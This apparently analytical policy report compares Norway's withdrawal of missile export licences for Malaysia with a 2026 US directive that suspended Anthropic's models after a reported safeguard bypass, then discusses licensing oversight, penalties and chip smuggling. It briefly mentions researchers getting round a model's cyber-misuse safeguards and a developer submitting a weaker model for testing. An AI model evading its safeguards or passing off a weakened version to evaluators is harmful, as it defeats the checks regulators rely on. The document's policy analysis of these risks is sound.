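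Sampling accounts would show whether a provider follows its own procedures. If the provider had skipped the identity check on 5 per cent of its accounts, a random sample of about 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Finding dangerous customers this way is far harder. With 100 dangerous accounts in a million, as in the earlier example, an auditor would have to sample almost 30,000 accounts for the same chance of including one, and would then have to recognise it.

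## Suspending and withdrawing licences

An inspector who finds weapons missing can't recover them, but the exporting state can stop further deliveries by suspending or withdrawing the buyer's licences. Norway can do either because of new information or changed conditions in the recipient state, so a buyer can lose its supply without having done anything wrong. This happened to Malaysia's navy in March 2026 and to customers of the AI company Anthropic in June.

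### Norwegian missiles for Malaysia

The Naval Strike Missile is an anti-ship missile made by the Norwegian company Kongsberg Defence & Aerospace. Malaysia ordered it in 2018 for six littoral combat ships, warships for coastal waters. According to Kongsberg's *Contract worth Euro 124M for NSM missiles to the Royal Malaysian Navy*, the order followed a 2015 agreement on shipboard equipment, and the missile would connect to the French company Naval Group's combat management system on the ships.

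According to Malaysia's defence minister, Mohamed Khaled Nordin, Norway withdrew its export approvals for missiles for naval ships in March 2026, days before delivery, when Malaysia had already paid nearly 95 per cent of the contract value (Baird Maritime, *Malaysia eyes legal recourse as Norway halts missile exports for naval ships*). The dispute became public only in May. On 6 May the minister said that a shift in Norway's export policy had affected the purchase (Rahmat, 2026, *Malaysia pursues diplomacy as missile contract faces uncertainty*).

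Norway's foreign ministry confirmed the revocation to the Associated Press, whose report appeared in Newsday. The ministry said Norway would limit exports of some of its most sensitive defence technologies to "our allies and closest partners" because the security situation in Europe and the world had changed. Norwegian officials also said they had not singled out Malaysia.

That ground fits poorly with Norway's regulations, which refer to changes in the recipient state or its region. The ministry cited no change in Malaysia. The regulations also refer to the general rules on reversing administrative decisions, which may have given officials more discretion. Outsiders will probably not learn which provision officials used. Utenriksdepartementet's *Eksport av forsvarsmateriell fra Norge og eksportkontroll i 2025* (2026), the foreign ministry's yearly report to parliament, explains that officials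 must keep individual cases secret even after a company or the press has made them public.

There is a reasonable case for the policy. Norway and several allies rely on this missile, and a navy that owns it learns how it flies and finds its target. If that knowledge reached Russia or China, the missile would be less useful to everyone who has it. But the same risk existed in 2018, and Norway left the licences in place for four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If the invasion changed Norway's assessment, Norway could have told Malaysia in 2022, giving it more time to find another missile.

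Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, protested by telephone to his Norwegian counterpart, Jonas Gahr Støre, and said publicly that contracts were "not confetti to be scattered in so capricious a manner". In June Malaysia put its claim at €226 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *Malaysia demands US$257 million from Norwegian firm over axed missile deal* (2026). About €130 million was for direct losses, mainly payments already made, and €96 million for additional costs and consequential damage. The minister called the final extra costs uncertain, since they depend on which replacement Malaysia chooses.

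Malaysia addressed the claim to Kongsberg and asked Norway to mediate. Kongsberg says that it followed the rules and that only the Norwegian authorities decide on licences. If Kongsberg made the sale conditional on a licence, as Norway advises, the claim will be harder to win, although Malaysia could argue that Kongsberg had obtained its licences and that the condition did not cover losing them. Berita Harian's *M’sia sifatkan usaha tuntut ganti rugi daripada Norway sukar* (2026) reports that by October Malaysia's defence ministry was calling the effort to recover the money long and difficult.

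By then the dispute had spread to companies that had no part in it. In July Malaysia's cabinet ordered the defence ministry to stop all new defence purchases from Norway (Malaysiakini, 2026). The ships are going ahead without missiles. The revocation contributed to the late handover of the first ship, according to *Pembatalan peluru berpandu antara punca LCS1 lewat* (Nizam, 2026). It was hardly the main cause, because the navy should have had five of the six ships by 2022, and the shipbuilder's failures had delayed the programme long before Norway acted.

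### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control directive on its two most capable models. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had the same underlying abilities but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations.

The directive was an is-informed letter, which the US Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a specific item or customer. It required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreign employees of Anthropic inside the United States. Customers had been using the models without a licence, so the department had none to withdraw, but the effect on those customers was the same as a withdrawal.

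*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds. One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees a factual basis for worrying about those services, given what the models could reportedly do, but knows of no precedent for using such grounds to apply controls to every foreign person in the world. The letter also treated remote access to a model as an export, which contradicted the department's earlier advisory opinions.

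A report that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks prompted the US directive to suspend access to the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, called the bypass narrow, and said that other public models could do what the demonstration had shown. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. Its more important argument was that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such bypasses, so a government that withdraws a model over any bypass would have to withdraw all of them. That argument is hard to answer, so a withdrawal rule needs some measure of how serious a bypass is.

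Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its other models available. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers of a preview version of Mythos also kept their access, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco. The order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had one of the best reasons to use the model because it helps European countries defend their networks.

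On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Albergotti and Smith (2026) in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5, which had far more users, remained unavailable.

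The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 was back online worldwide by 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The June decision was made without such a scale.

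Testing a model before release is less disruptive than withdrawing it once people use it, just as Sweden's inspectorate saves trouble by discouraging a sale before the company signs a contract. But testing can't replace the power to withdraw. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic worked with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute for weeks, and testers spent thousands of hours on the safeguards. The government still learned of the bypass that led to the directive.

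### Notice, cost and what the buyer kept

| | Norway and Malaysia | United States and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Days before delivery, eight years after the order | None |
| Ground | Sensitive technology only for allies and closest partners | National security, after a reported safeguard bypass |
| Who bore the cost | Malaysia, and Kongsberg if the claim succeeds | Anthropic and its customers, including Americans |
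| Reversal | None by October | Partial after 14 days, complete after 18 |
| What the buyer kept | Ships designed for the missile, but no missiles | Past answers and access to other Anthropic models |

Giving notice before withdrawing a licence is riskier for weapons than for hosted AI models. If Norway had given Malaysia 90 days' notice, Kongsberg could have delivered the missiles in the meantime, and Norway could not have recalled them. A government has to stop a weapon before it ships, but it can end access to a hosted model on any day, so it loses less by waiting. A hostile user could still do harm during the notice period, which is a good reason to act at once against a known attacker but a weak one for cutting off a hospital without warning.

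The Commerce Department has since given notice in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, which allows data centres that already serve Chinese customers 90 days to get a licence. The difference is partly that a reported bypass is more urgent than a long-standing rental contract. By that reasoning, Norway's decision most needed a long warning, because it followed a change of policy and not a reported incident in Malaysia.

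Neither government paid for its decision. Norway faces a diplomatic quarrel, but the claim went to Kongsberg. Anthropic lost the use of its best product after a letter from the US Commerce Department. Officials who don't have to pay for a withdrawal are likely to order one too readily or spend too little time considering a narrower alternative.

France, by contrast, refunded the buyer in a similar case. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, France held back two helicopter carriers that Russia had ordered and largely paid for. In August 2015 it agreed to repay about €950 million, and it then sold both ships to Egypt. France could afford the refund partly because it found another buyer. Norway may also find one, since its allies want the missile. A refund would not have given Malaysia its missiles, but it would have left Malaysia with money to buy others and less cause for complaint.

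Refunding subscription fees would make up for little of the disruption to AI customers. A company that pays €2,000 a month for a model may have built its customer service around it. Compensating every such company for lost business would be unworkable, so advance warning and a working substitute matter more to them than money.

### How earlier suspensions ended

Governments have more often suspended licences than revoked them days before a delivery.

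| Exporter and buyer | Restricted from | Reopened | Circumstances of reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland and the UAE | July 2012 | September 2012 | New declarations with a right of inspection |
| Norway and the UAE | Start of 2018 | 2025 | First exports since 2019 |
| Sweden and Türkiye | October 2019 | September 2022 | Sweden was seeking Turkish consent to join NATO |
| Norway and Türkiye | 2019 | September 2024 | Return to ordinary licensing |

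Only the Swiss suspension ended with a specific change to what the buyer had to promise. Sweden lifted its restrictions because its own interests had changed. The case of the UAE in Norway is less clear, since the war in Yemen had quietened by 2025 but the UAE was facing accusations over Sudan. Buyers usually can't tell what they would have to do to end a suspension, which limits the pressure on them to change their behaviour.

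Utenriksdepartementet stresses that its 2024 decision on Türkiye only allowed officials to consider applications again, and that they would still refuse any that failed the guidelines. Trade has been slow to return. In 2025 Norway exported military equipment worth NOK 16.4 million to Türkiye and NOK 2.2 million to the UAE, out of total defence-related exports of about NOK 21.3 billion. Most of the UAE figure was for training equipment. These figures will probably rise, since contracts take time to produce deliveries, but a customer that has spent five years without a supplier has usually found another or learned to make the product.

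An American arms embargo on Türkiye helped to create a supplier that other countries can turn to when they are cut off. The United States imposed the embargo in 1975, after the Turkish invasion of Cyprus, and lifted it in 1978. The Turkish armed forces' foundation set up the electronics company Aselsan in the embargo's first year, and Türkiye has since built up its own arms industry, which now makes an anti-ship missile called the Atmaca. When Malaysia was looking for a replacement for the Norwegian missile, it considered Türkiye, South Korea and two unnamed European states, according to *Malaysia narrows hunt for replacement missiles after Norway axes contract* (Daniele, 2026).

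### Weights, chips and hosted access

Withdrawing a licence for model weights would achieve little once the buyer has the file. The foreign ministry's guide for exporters, Utenriksdepartementet's *Veileder for eksport av teknologi* (2025), notes that a company can export a physical item temporarily but often cannot recall technology. The buyer would lose the right to use the weights but could still run them. Withdrawal would still stop new versions and technical help, and an honest buyer might delete the file. If the developer had encrypted the weights and issued keys that expire after a month, it could refuse to renew them, though a buyer with physical access to the machines might extract the keys.

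A government can stop the next shipment of chips, and the manufacturer can stop repairs and software updates, but chips already in a data centre, much like missiles already delivered, keep working for years. Withdrawing a licence therefore hurts a buyer that is still building its data centre much more than one that has finished, and a buyer that expects a withdrawal will order early.

Hosted access is the only one of the three that a government can end completely within hours and restore just as fast. The provider can also act more narrowly by closing one account, blocking all requests of one kind, or switching a group of customers to a weaker model. In June the Commerce Department could not act this precisely because its directive defined the forbidden users by nationality, so that a Canadian engineer in Ohio needed a licence but an American tourist in Paris did not. A provider may know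 a customer's email address, payment card and network location, but none of these proves citizenship.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Such controls would make the next directive easier to obey, but providers would have to collect identity documents from hundreds of millions of people in case a government asked, and those records would attract thieves. The problem comes from the wording of the directive. An authority could avoid it by naming the organisations or countries that must lose access, or the abilities that the provider must block, because a provider can act on those quickly.

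Officials have one good argument for switching off the whole model. If someone has found a way around its safeguards, the same method may also defeat any attempt to block only the dangerous requests. Switching the model off is then the only sure measure while engineers examine the problem. That justifies a shutdown of a few days, but it does less to justify waiting 14 days before the first exemption, or granting that exemption only to American organisations when ENISA was also an obvious candidate.

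A licence for a hosted model could settle much of this beforehand. It could let the authority suspend access immediately in an emergency, for perhaps seven days, and require written reasons for any extension. A policy change not prompted by an emergency would need 90 days' notice. The licence could also list a small group of hospitals, network defenders and public agencies, including foreign ones, that would keep their access unless the authority had evidence against them specifically. Some attackers might hide in that group, so its members would need the stronger identity checks that providers already use for restricted models.

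Hosted models are easy to switch off, which is also a danger for their customers. If Norway had delivered the missiles, Malaysia could have used them for years without Norway's goodwill. A customer of a hosted model depends on the provider for as long as it uses the model. A government will also be more willing to cut off access if it can reverse the decision in two weeks.

### Buyers who look for other suppliers

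A withdrawal affects even customers who kept their access, because it changes how likely they think they are to lose it. If losing its AI model would cost a bank in Frankfurt €100,000 a day, an 18-day interruption would cost €1.8 million. If the bank expects one such interruption every ten years, it should be willing to pay up to €180,000 a year for a backup that could take over fully. If the June withdrawal leads it to expect one every three years, the figure rises to €600,000. A backup that can do only half the work is worth about half as much.

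The cheapest backup is a second American model, which helps if the government's complaint concerns one company but not if an order covers all American providers. On the day of the first exemption, another developer, OpenAI, released its new models only to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, so a bank that had switched to OpenAI would probably have had to wait for its newest models as well. A bank that wants protection from US government restrictions needs a European provider or an open-weight model on its own servers. Nobody could cut off its access to the open-weight model, but that model would be some months behind the best.

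Governments and institutions in Europe and Asia had begun to pay for such independence before June 2026. In 2025 the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product, after American sanctions on its prosecutor raised fears that the court could lose Microsoft's services. In August that year South Korea chose five teams to build national models, and in September two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model trained on the Alps machine in Lugano. These decisions all came too early to be reactions to the directive, and national pride and industrial policy also played a part.

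It is unclear how many AI customers the directive itself drove away. Access returned so quickly that a company that began looking for a replacement in June could have stopped by July. Any lasting shift will show up later, when customers renew or drop yearly contracts. Malaysia's response to Norway is firmer evidence, because a cabinet ordered it. It is also easier for a government to stop buying missiles from Norway, which has many competitors, than for a company to give up the strongest AI models, which three American firms make.

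Norway's reputation among distant buyers probably does it little harm. In 2025 about 91 per cent of its exports of arms and ammunition, and 94 per cent of its exports of other military equipment, went to NATO members and other European countries, which the new policy favours. But American AI companies sell to almost everyone. If their foreign customers move to open-weight models out of caution, the next US directive will reach fewer of the people the government worries about, since it can't switch off a model that runs on someone else's computer.

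## Overseeing the licensing authority and prosecuting violations

Norway's revocation of the Malaysian missile licences and the US directive on Anthropic's models both caused large losses for outsiders, who learned little about the reasons. Licensing offices do much of their work in secret, because an application reveals a company's plans and a frank assessment of a buyer may offend the buyer's government. Parliaments, auditors, courts and journalists have tried to check on these offices, and journalists have often been the first to find out what the offices were doing.

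### Who sees the decisions

Sweden shows politicians some export cases before a deal exists. In 1984 its parliament decided to set up an advisory board on arms exports, and in 1996 the Government turned it into the Export Control Council. Members may read the documents in every licence case, according to the Swedish Government, and the ISP's director-general reports all licence decisions to them. In 2025 the Council met five times and advised on six cases, all about military equipment.

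The ISP's director-general also chairs the Council and decides which cases to bring to it, so the official being supervised largely sets the agenda. Because the Council's discussions are secret to protect exporters' plans, a member who objects to a sale can't tell voters. However, every party from the Left Party to the Sweden Democrats has access to the same files, so the ISP could hardly hide a bad decision from all of them. But parties that heard about a sale in advance may be slow to criticise it later.

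The Government publishes a yearly report, which it first presented in 1985. For military equipment, the report covers every stage: marketing, the notices that companies file four weeks before a tender, licences and deliveries. For dual-use items, it covers nothing after the licence, so a member of the Swedish parliament can find out how many dual-use licences the ISP granted for China but not what the companies shipped.

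Norway has partly closed this gap. The government's yearly white paper to parliament includes dual-use items sold for military use, which came to about NOK 807 million in 2024, twice the 2023 figure. Members of parliament can at least ask why these sales doubled. The figures still exclude dual-use exports to civilian buyers.

In Switzerland, SECO long argued that only parliament's oversight committee should receive details of arms exports, and that publishing them could displease importing countries. After a journalist went to court, the Federal Court ruled that SECO must name the exporting firms unless a business secret is involved, according to Swissinfo's *Court orders Swiss authorities to publish arms export data*. Swissinfo reports that the news magazine *Die Wochenzeitung* got the names only after a five-year legal dispute. Swiss voters can also overrule parliament on arms export law,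 but they have no say in individual licences.

Courts protect exporters too. In 2020 SECO suspected the Zurich company Galika of concealing exports that would help Russia's arms industry. According to a lawyer's summary of the Federal Administrative Court's January 2021 ruling, the authorities had made several procedural errors (Brunner, 2021). An office that acts on secret intelligence will often face this problem, because a company can't answer evidence it hasn't seen.

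### Bofors and the Saudi missile factory

In March 1986 India ordered about 400 howitzers from the Swedish company Bofors for roughly SEK 8.4 billion. Sweden's prime minister, Olof Palme, had personally promoted the sale. In April 1987 Swedish Radio reported that Bofors had paid bribes to win the contract. Sweden's National Audit Bureau confirmed that June that the company had made large payments connected with the contract, but the Swedish government kept part of the audit report confidential, even from India. A Swedish prosecutor closed the criminal inquiry in 1988, and Indian courts later threw out the main bribery charges. Rajiv Gandhi, India's prime minister, lost the 1989 election largely over the affair. A Delhi court cleared him of bribery in 2004, after his death.

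India reacted more strongly than Sweden, banning agents from arms deals and buying no new heavy howitzers for about thirty years. Swedish licensing stayed inside the government until the ISP took it over in 1996. Sweden's controls on bribery in arms sales still rely heavily on the industry. The Government "expects" companies to have a clear anti-corruption policy, and the trade association SOFF, which covers more than 95 per cent of the country's defence companies, makes its members sign an ethics policy. A licence condition would be firmer, because the ISP could then withdraw a company's licence if a court found bribery.

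Bofors also smuggled anti-aircraft missiles to Dubai and Bahrain through Singapore, using false end-user certificates. A Swedish court convicted former executives in 1989 and gave them suspended sentences.

The state was more directly involved in the Saudi missile factory plan over which Sweden's defence minister lost his post in 2012. The defence research agency, which advises the ISP, had been planning the factory since 2007. One of its officials set up the front company with cash borrowed from Swedish military intelligence, according to DefenceTalk. The company had the licences it needed, according to DefenceTalk's *Swedish government hides plan for Saudi weapons plant*. The paperwork did not reveal who was behind the company.

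A prosecutor closed the inquiry into breach of trust in September 2012, according to The Local's *Sweden drops Saudi arms deal probe* (2012). The Government appointed a committee that year to review the export rules, and its work led to the democracy criterion of 2018. Parliament had asked for tighter rules on sales to dictatorships in 2011, so the affair probably added pressure to a reform already under way. The same conflict of interest could easily arise with AI, for example if a national AI institute tested models for the licensing office while helping a foreign partner build one.

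### Kongsberg's controllers in Leningrad

In 1981 Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker, agreed to supply the Soviet Union with electronic controllers for four milling machines made by Japan's Toshiba Machine. Wicken (1988) reconstructs the sale in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*. Toshiba Machine's share was worth $17 million and Kongsberg's about $2 million. The machines stood two storeys high and could cut ship propellers up to 11 metres across.

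Western export rules allowed controllers that moved a machine along two axes at once. Kongsberg listed its permitted two-axis model in its paperwork but delivered a version that handled nine. Toshiba claimed that its machines were also two-axis models, for civilian work on Leningrad's power supply, but they went to the city's Baltic shipyard, which used them to make propellers. Neither Norwegian nor Japanese customs could check the claims, because in practice both countries relied on the companies' own controls and paperwork.

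Cocom, the group of Western states that agreed these rules, could not have caught the sale either. It was not based on a treaty and had a secretariat of about a dozen people, according to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989). The sale came to light because Hitori Kumagai, the Moscow representative of the Japanese trading firm that arranged the contact, lost his job. He reportedly asked Toshiba for money to keep quiet, and when it refused he wrote to Cocom in December 1985.

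American politicians blamed the machines for making Soviet submarines quieter, although some had become quieter before the machines arrived. Jesse Helms, a Republican senator, spoke of treason against the free world, and in 1988 Congress barred Kongsberg from US government contracts for three years.

Norway passed its Export Control Act on 18 December 1987, less than a year after American officials had told it about the sale. The act does not mention Kongsberg, but its timing and contents leave little doubt that the two are connected. As set out in the Norwegian Government's *Control of the Export of Strategic Goods, Services, Technology, etc* (1987), the ministry may inspect a company's premises and accounts, and giving false information in support of an export is a crime. These provisions address what went wrong in 1981, when officials saw only the company's description of its product.

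A licensing office for AI would also depend on the exporter's description. A developer could submit a weak version of a model for testing and export a stronger one, and the two files might look identical to anyone who didn't run them. To guard against this, the office can record the tested file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector can later compute the delivered copy's hash and compare the two.

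### The Swiss audit of 2018

The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Audit of the control of the transfer of war material* (2018) is the only one of the four cases in which an official overseer found the fault. The auditors checked a set of licences from 2016 and found that SECO had applied the rules correctly every time. They criticised the rules themselves, because changes to the ordinance and confidential decrees by the Federal Council had made the law steadily friendlier to business over twenty years. They also reminded SECO to keep a critical distance from the companies it supervised and their lobbyists.

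Swiss companies have found legal ways around a refused licence. SECO refused to let one company export pistol components to Saudi Arabia, and the Federal Council refused to let it send them there through the United States. The company still reached the Saudi market through production and licence agreements in the EU. Another firm exported telescopic sights to Iran through Italy in 2007. A court convicted it in 2014, but it won on appeal by showing that the sights also had civilian uses, which put them under the looser Goods Control Act.

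The Local reported that SECO sharply rejected the audit. Swiss television obtained an uncensored copy, which put the 2016 approval rate at almost 99 per cent, according to Swissinfo's *Uncensored report on arms exports reveals shortcomings*. As in Sweden, a low refusal rate is weak evidence of lax licensing. The findings about secret decrees were more serious, because companies and members of parliament can't challenge interpretations they have never seen.

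SECO had increased its company audits significantly by 2021, according to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Follow-up audit of recommendations* (2021). The Federal Council took much longer to become more open about its decisions of principle. It made no new ones between 2018 and 2021, so the auditors could not tell whether it would publish them. The war in Ukraine then forced it to make many, which it announced in press releases unless it expected to write them into the ordinance. The Audit Office's *Follow-up audit on the implementation of a key recommendation* (2025) accepted this as full implementation of the recommendation, seven years after the original audit.

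### Congress and the courts on the June 2026 directive

The directive that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline affected every foreign user, but it had less review beforehand than an ordinary licence application, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that an is-informed letter doesn't need those departments' formal sign-off, and that this one had no interagency review (S&P Global (2026)). He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another office in the Commerce Department, does such assessments.

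The best argument for this arrangement is speed, since four departments seldom agree within hours. The need for speed justifies skipping the review on the first day, but not for all 18 days the restrictions lasted.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already raised the point in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which put twelve questions to the Commerce Department. The members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 export control law sets out for identifying emerging technologies. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether officials had let the developer fix the problem first, and who would decide when to restore access.

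The department's own letters said little about these matters. The order threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown points out that the law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and that the order did not name one. The 26 June letter easing the restrictions mentioned "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work on protocols but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Another developer could not tell from these phrases how to avoid a similar order.

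One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government after its developers in Canada lost access to the models. The San Jose company, which makes software for lawyers, called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control law (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Customers have few other arguments, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the statute under which courts normally review federal agencies.

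Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Shutzer said the question had been whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", which no court has answered. The government has previously sought to end a lawsuit on similar grounds. When publishers of files for 3-D printed guns challenged export controls on them, it asked a Texas court to dismiss the claims because it no longer regulated the files under those rules (Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023)).

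A court case normally takes months, so a government that withdraws an order after two or three weeks will rarely face a ruling on it. A law on AI licensing could let a court decide whether an emergency order was lawful even after it has ended. An inspector general or audit office could carry out the same review more cheaply if it had the right to see the classified evidence.

### Penalties and smuggling cases

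Norway's act allows up to five years in prison for a deliberate violation and up to two for a negligent one. Swedish prosecutors can treat an unlicensed shipment as smuggling, which normally carries up to two years, or up to six for a gross offence. Swiss law allows up to ten years in serious cases, and the US export control law allows up to twenty.

Financial penalties probably matter more to a large company. Suppose a firm earns $10 million from an illegal sale of $100 million. In the United States, BIS can impose a civil penalty of twice the value of the transaction, or $200 million, so the expected penalty exceeds the profit if the chance of getting caught is more than 5 per cent. The Swiss criminal code caps fines on companies at CHF 5 million, which would not cancel the profit even if the firm were certain to get caught. Swiss courts can also confiscate the proceeds, which would be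 the main deterrent in a case like this.

American prosecutors have brought a series of cases over AI chips, and Singapore has one of its own. The values come from the authorities.

| Case | Alleged or admitted scale | Stage when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, early 2025 | Servers worth about $390 million | Three men charged |
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 Nvidia A100 chips exported, with more planned | Four people charged |
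| Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips | A company and its owner had pleaded guilty |
| New York, March 2026 | About $2.5 billion in server sales through a Southeast Asian buyer | Three people charged |

The New York case alone is worth about twenty times BIS's enforcement budget of $122 million. All four cases concern hardware, which leaves invoices, shipping records and serial numbers. A prosecutor would have less evidence to show a jury if the crime were sending a file or sharing a login. Before November 2026, renting out chips abroad was also usually legal.

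Policy changes can also undermine a prosecution. On the day prosecutors announced the Texas case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, the same chip the defendants had smuggled. Their conduct was still illegal because they had no license. But a jury may doubt that the chip gravely threatens national security when the government has since agreed to let Nvidia sell it to China.

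Investigations are slow, and politicians may suspect interference. Commerce opened its inquiry into the cloud company Megaspeed in 2024, and the first related charges came in December 2026. EconoTimes reports that House Democrats have asked whether officials halted the inquiry or handed it over. The Commerce and Justice Departments say that Justice took the lead after BIS agents made an on-site check in Singapore in June 2025, and their public statement alleged no wrongdoing by Commerce officials. Prosecutors usually can't discuss an open case, so Congress will have trouble settling the matter until the case ends.

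### Staff and workload

| Office | Workload | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's DEKSA, 2025 | 3,971 new cases, 32 permanent staff at year's end | About 124 cases per employee |
| Sweden's ISP, 2025 | 50 compliance visits, 559 holders of military licences | A visit every 11 years at best |
| Swiss intelligence service's office against illegal arms trade, 2018 | One full-time employee | No cover for absence |

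The Swedish figure is optimistic because some of the 50 visits went to companies that make only dual-use items. The ISP can reasonably visit big exporters more often and skip small subcontractors. The Swiss office had only one employee, but a worse problem was that nobody told that employee about possible violations by arms companies or about ongoing proceedings.

BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. At the July hearing Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. His question was fair, because more agents would not have made the June directive any clearer. They would help with smuggling, where the rules are fairly clear and the hard part is finding the chips.

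An office that licensed frontier models would have far fewer companies to supervise. If there were a dozen providers, 48 visits a year would reach each of them every three months. The visits would take more expertise than checking an arms maker's files, and the office would compete for staff with the companies it inspects.

The ISP covers a large part of its costs with fees from its control activities. Four companies in the Saab group made about half of Sweden's military equipment sales in 2025, so the ISP already supervises one dominant firm. An AI office that depended on fees from three or four developers would be in a weaker position than the ISP, and a budget approved by parliament would be safer.

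### What an AI licensing office could adopt

The Swedish council would also work well for AI licensing. A few legislators from every party could read the files on unreleased models without exposing trade secrets, as a public hearing would. They would need their own technical advisers. In an emergency, the licensing office could act first and inform the legislators within 24 hours, the deadline that Switzerland's revised arms law sets when the government departs from its licensing criteria.

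The office should also require delivery reports from the start, to avoid Sweden's gap in dual-use data. A developer would report each copy of its weights it sent abroad and who received it. A chip exporter would report the number of chips at each site. A provider of hosted models would report its accounts by country and its approved customers for restricted models. The office would give Parliament the full reports and publish the totals.

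Companies will object that even totals reveal too much, and sometimes they will be right. If only one provider sells to Oman, the total for Oman reveals that provider's sales, and the office would have to combine Oman with its neighbours. But Sweden's yearly report lists the country's 15 largest arms companies and their sales, and Saab still wins contracts. Switzerland's highest court did not accept that naming exporters threatened the national interest. Companies should have to explain what harm publishing each figure would do.

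A public order should not describe how to bypass a model's safeguards, and intelligence about a particular buyer may have to stay classified. The office can still publish the legal basis for an order, how serious it judges the problem to be and what the developer must do to end the restriction. It should also publish any new interpretation of the law, such as the June decision to treat remote access to a model as an export.

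Outside auditors would need to run tests as well as read files. They could take a sample of approved models, repeat the capability tests and see whether they would have reached the same decision. The Swiss example suggests that they should also have the authority to criticise the rules, since the Swiss auditors found nothing wrong with the individual licences.

Insiders and journalists exposed the Bofors payments, the Saudi factory and the Kongsberg sale before any official overseer did. Secrecy rules make such disclosures harder. Norway's act imposes a duty of secrecy on anyone who obtains information under it, with exceptions for tax officials and prosecutors but not the press. AI developers usually add confidentiality agreements. An AI licensing law could let employees of developers and of the licensing office take evidence directly to the legislators' council or the auditors, and forbid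 employers from punishing them for it.

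## Coordinating with other supplier countries

Good oversight at home doesn't stop a foreign competitor from selling what the licensing office has refused. If Sweden refuses to license a radar for export to a government, and an Italian company then sells that government a similar one, the buyer still gets its radar and Sweden loses the sale. Swedish exporters will cite that loss the next time the ISP considers a refusal.

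Suppose five countries make a comparable product, and each, deciding alone, has an 80 per cent chance of refusing a particular buyer. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. With ten suppliers it is about 11 per cent. A refusal can still make the buyer wait, pay more or accept a worse product, but suppliers who want to keep the buyer from getting the item at all have to act together.

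### Lists that any member can block

Supplier states coordinate mainly through five informal groups, called export control regimes.

| Regime | Main subject | Participating states | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use items | 42 | Yes | No |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear items | 48 | Yes | Yes |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles and drones | 35 | Yes | No |
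| Zangger Committee | Nuclear items under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Australia Group | Chemical and biological items | 42, plus the EU | No | No |

Cooperation in the regimes is a political commitment with no legal force, according to the Swedish Government. The members agree on lists, and each state writes them into its own law and decides its own licences. Any member of Cocom, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, could block another's sale of a listed item to the Soviet bloc, whereas a Wassenaar member can block only changes to the list.

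The regimes decide by consensus, so Russia alone can keep a new item off the Wassenaar list. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) warned that Russia was reportedly hampering new controls in Wassenaar and in the missile and nuclear groups. Wassenaar still approved some further proposals at its 2025 plenary.

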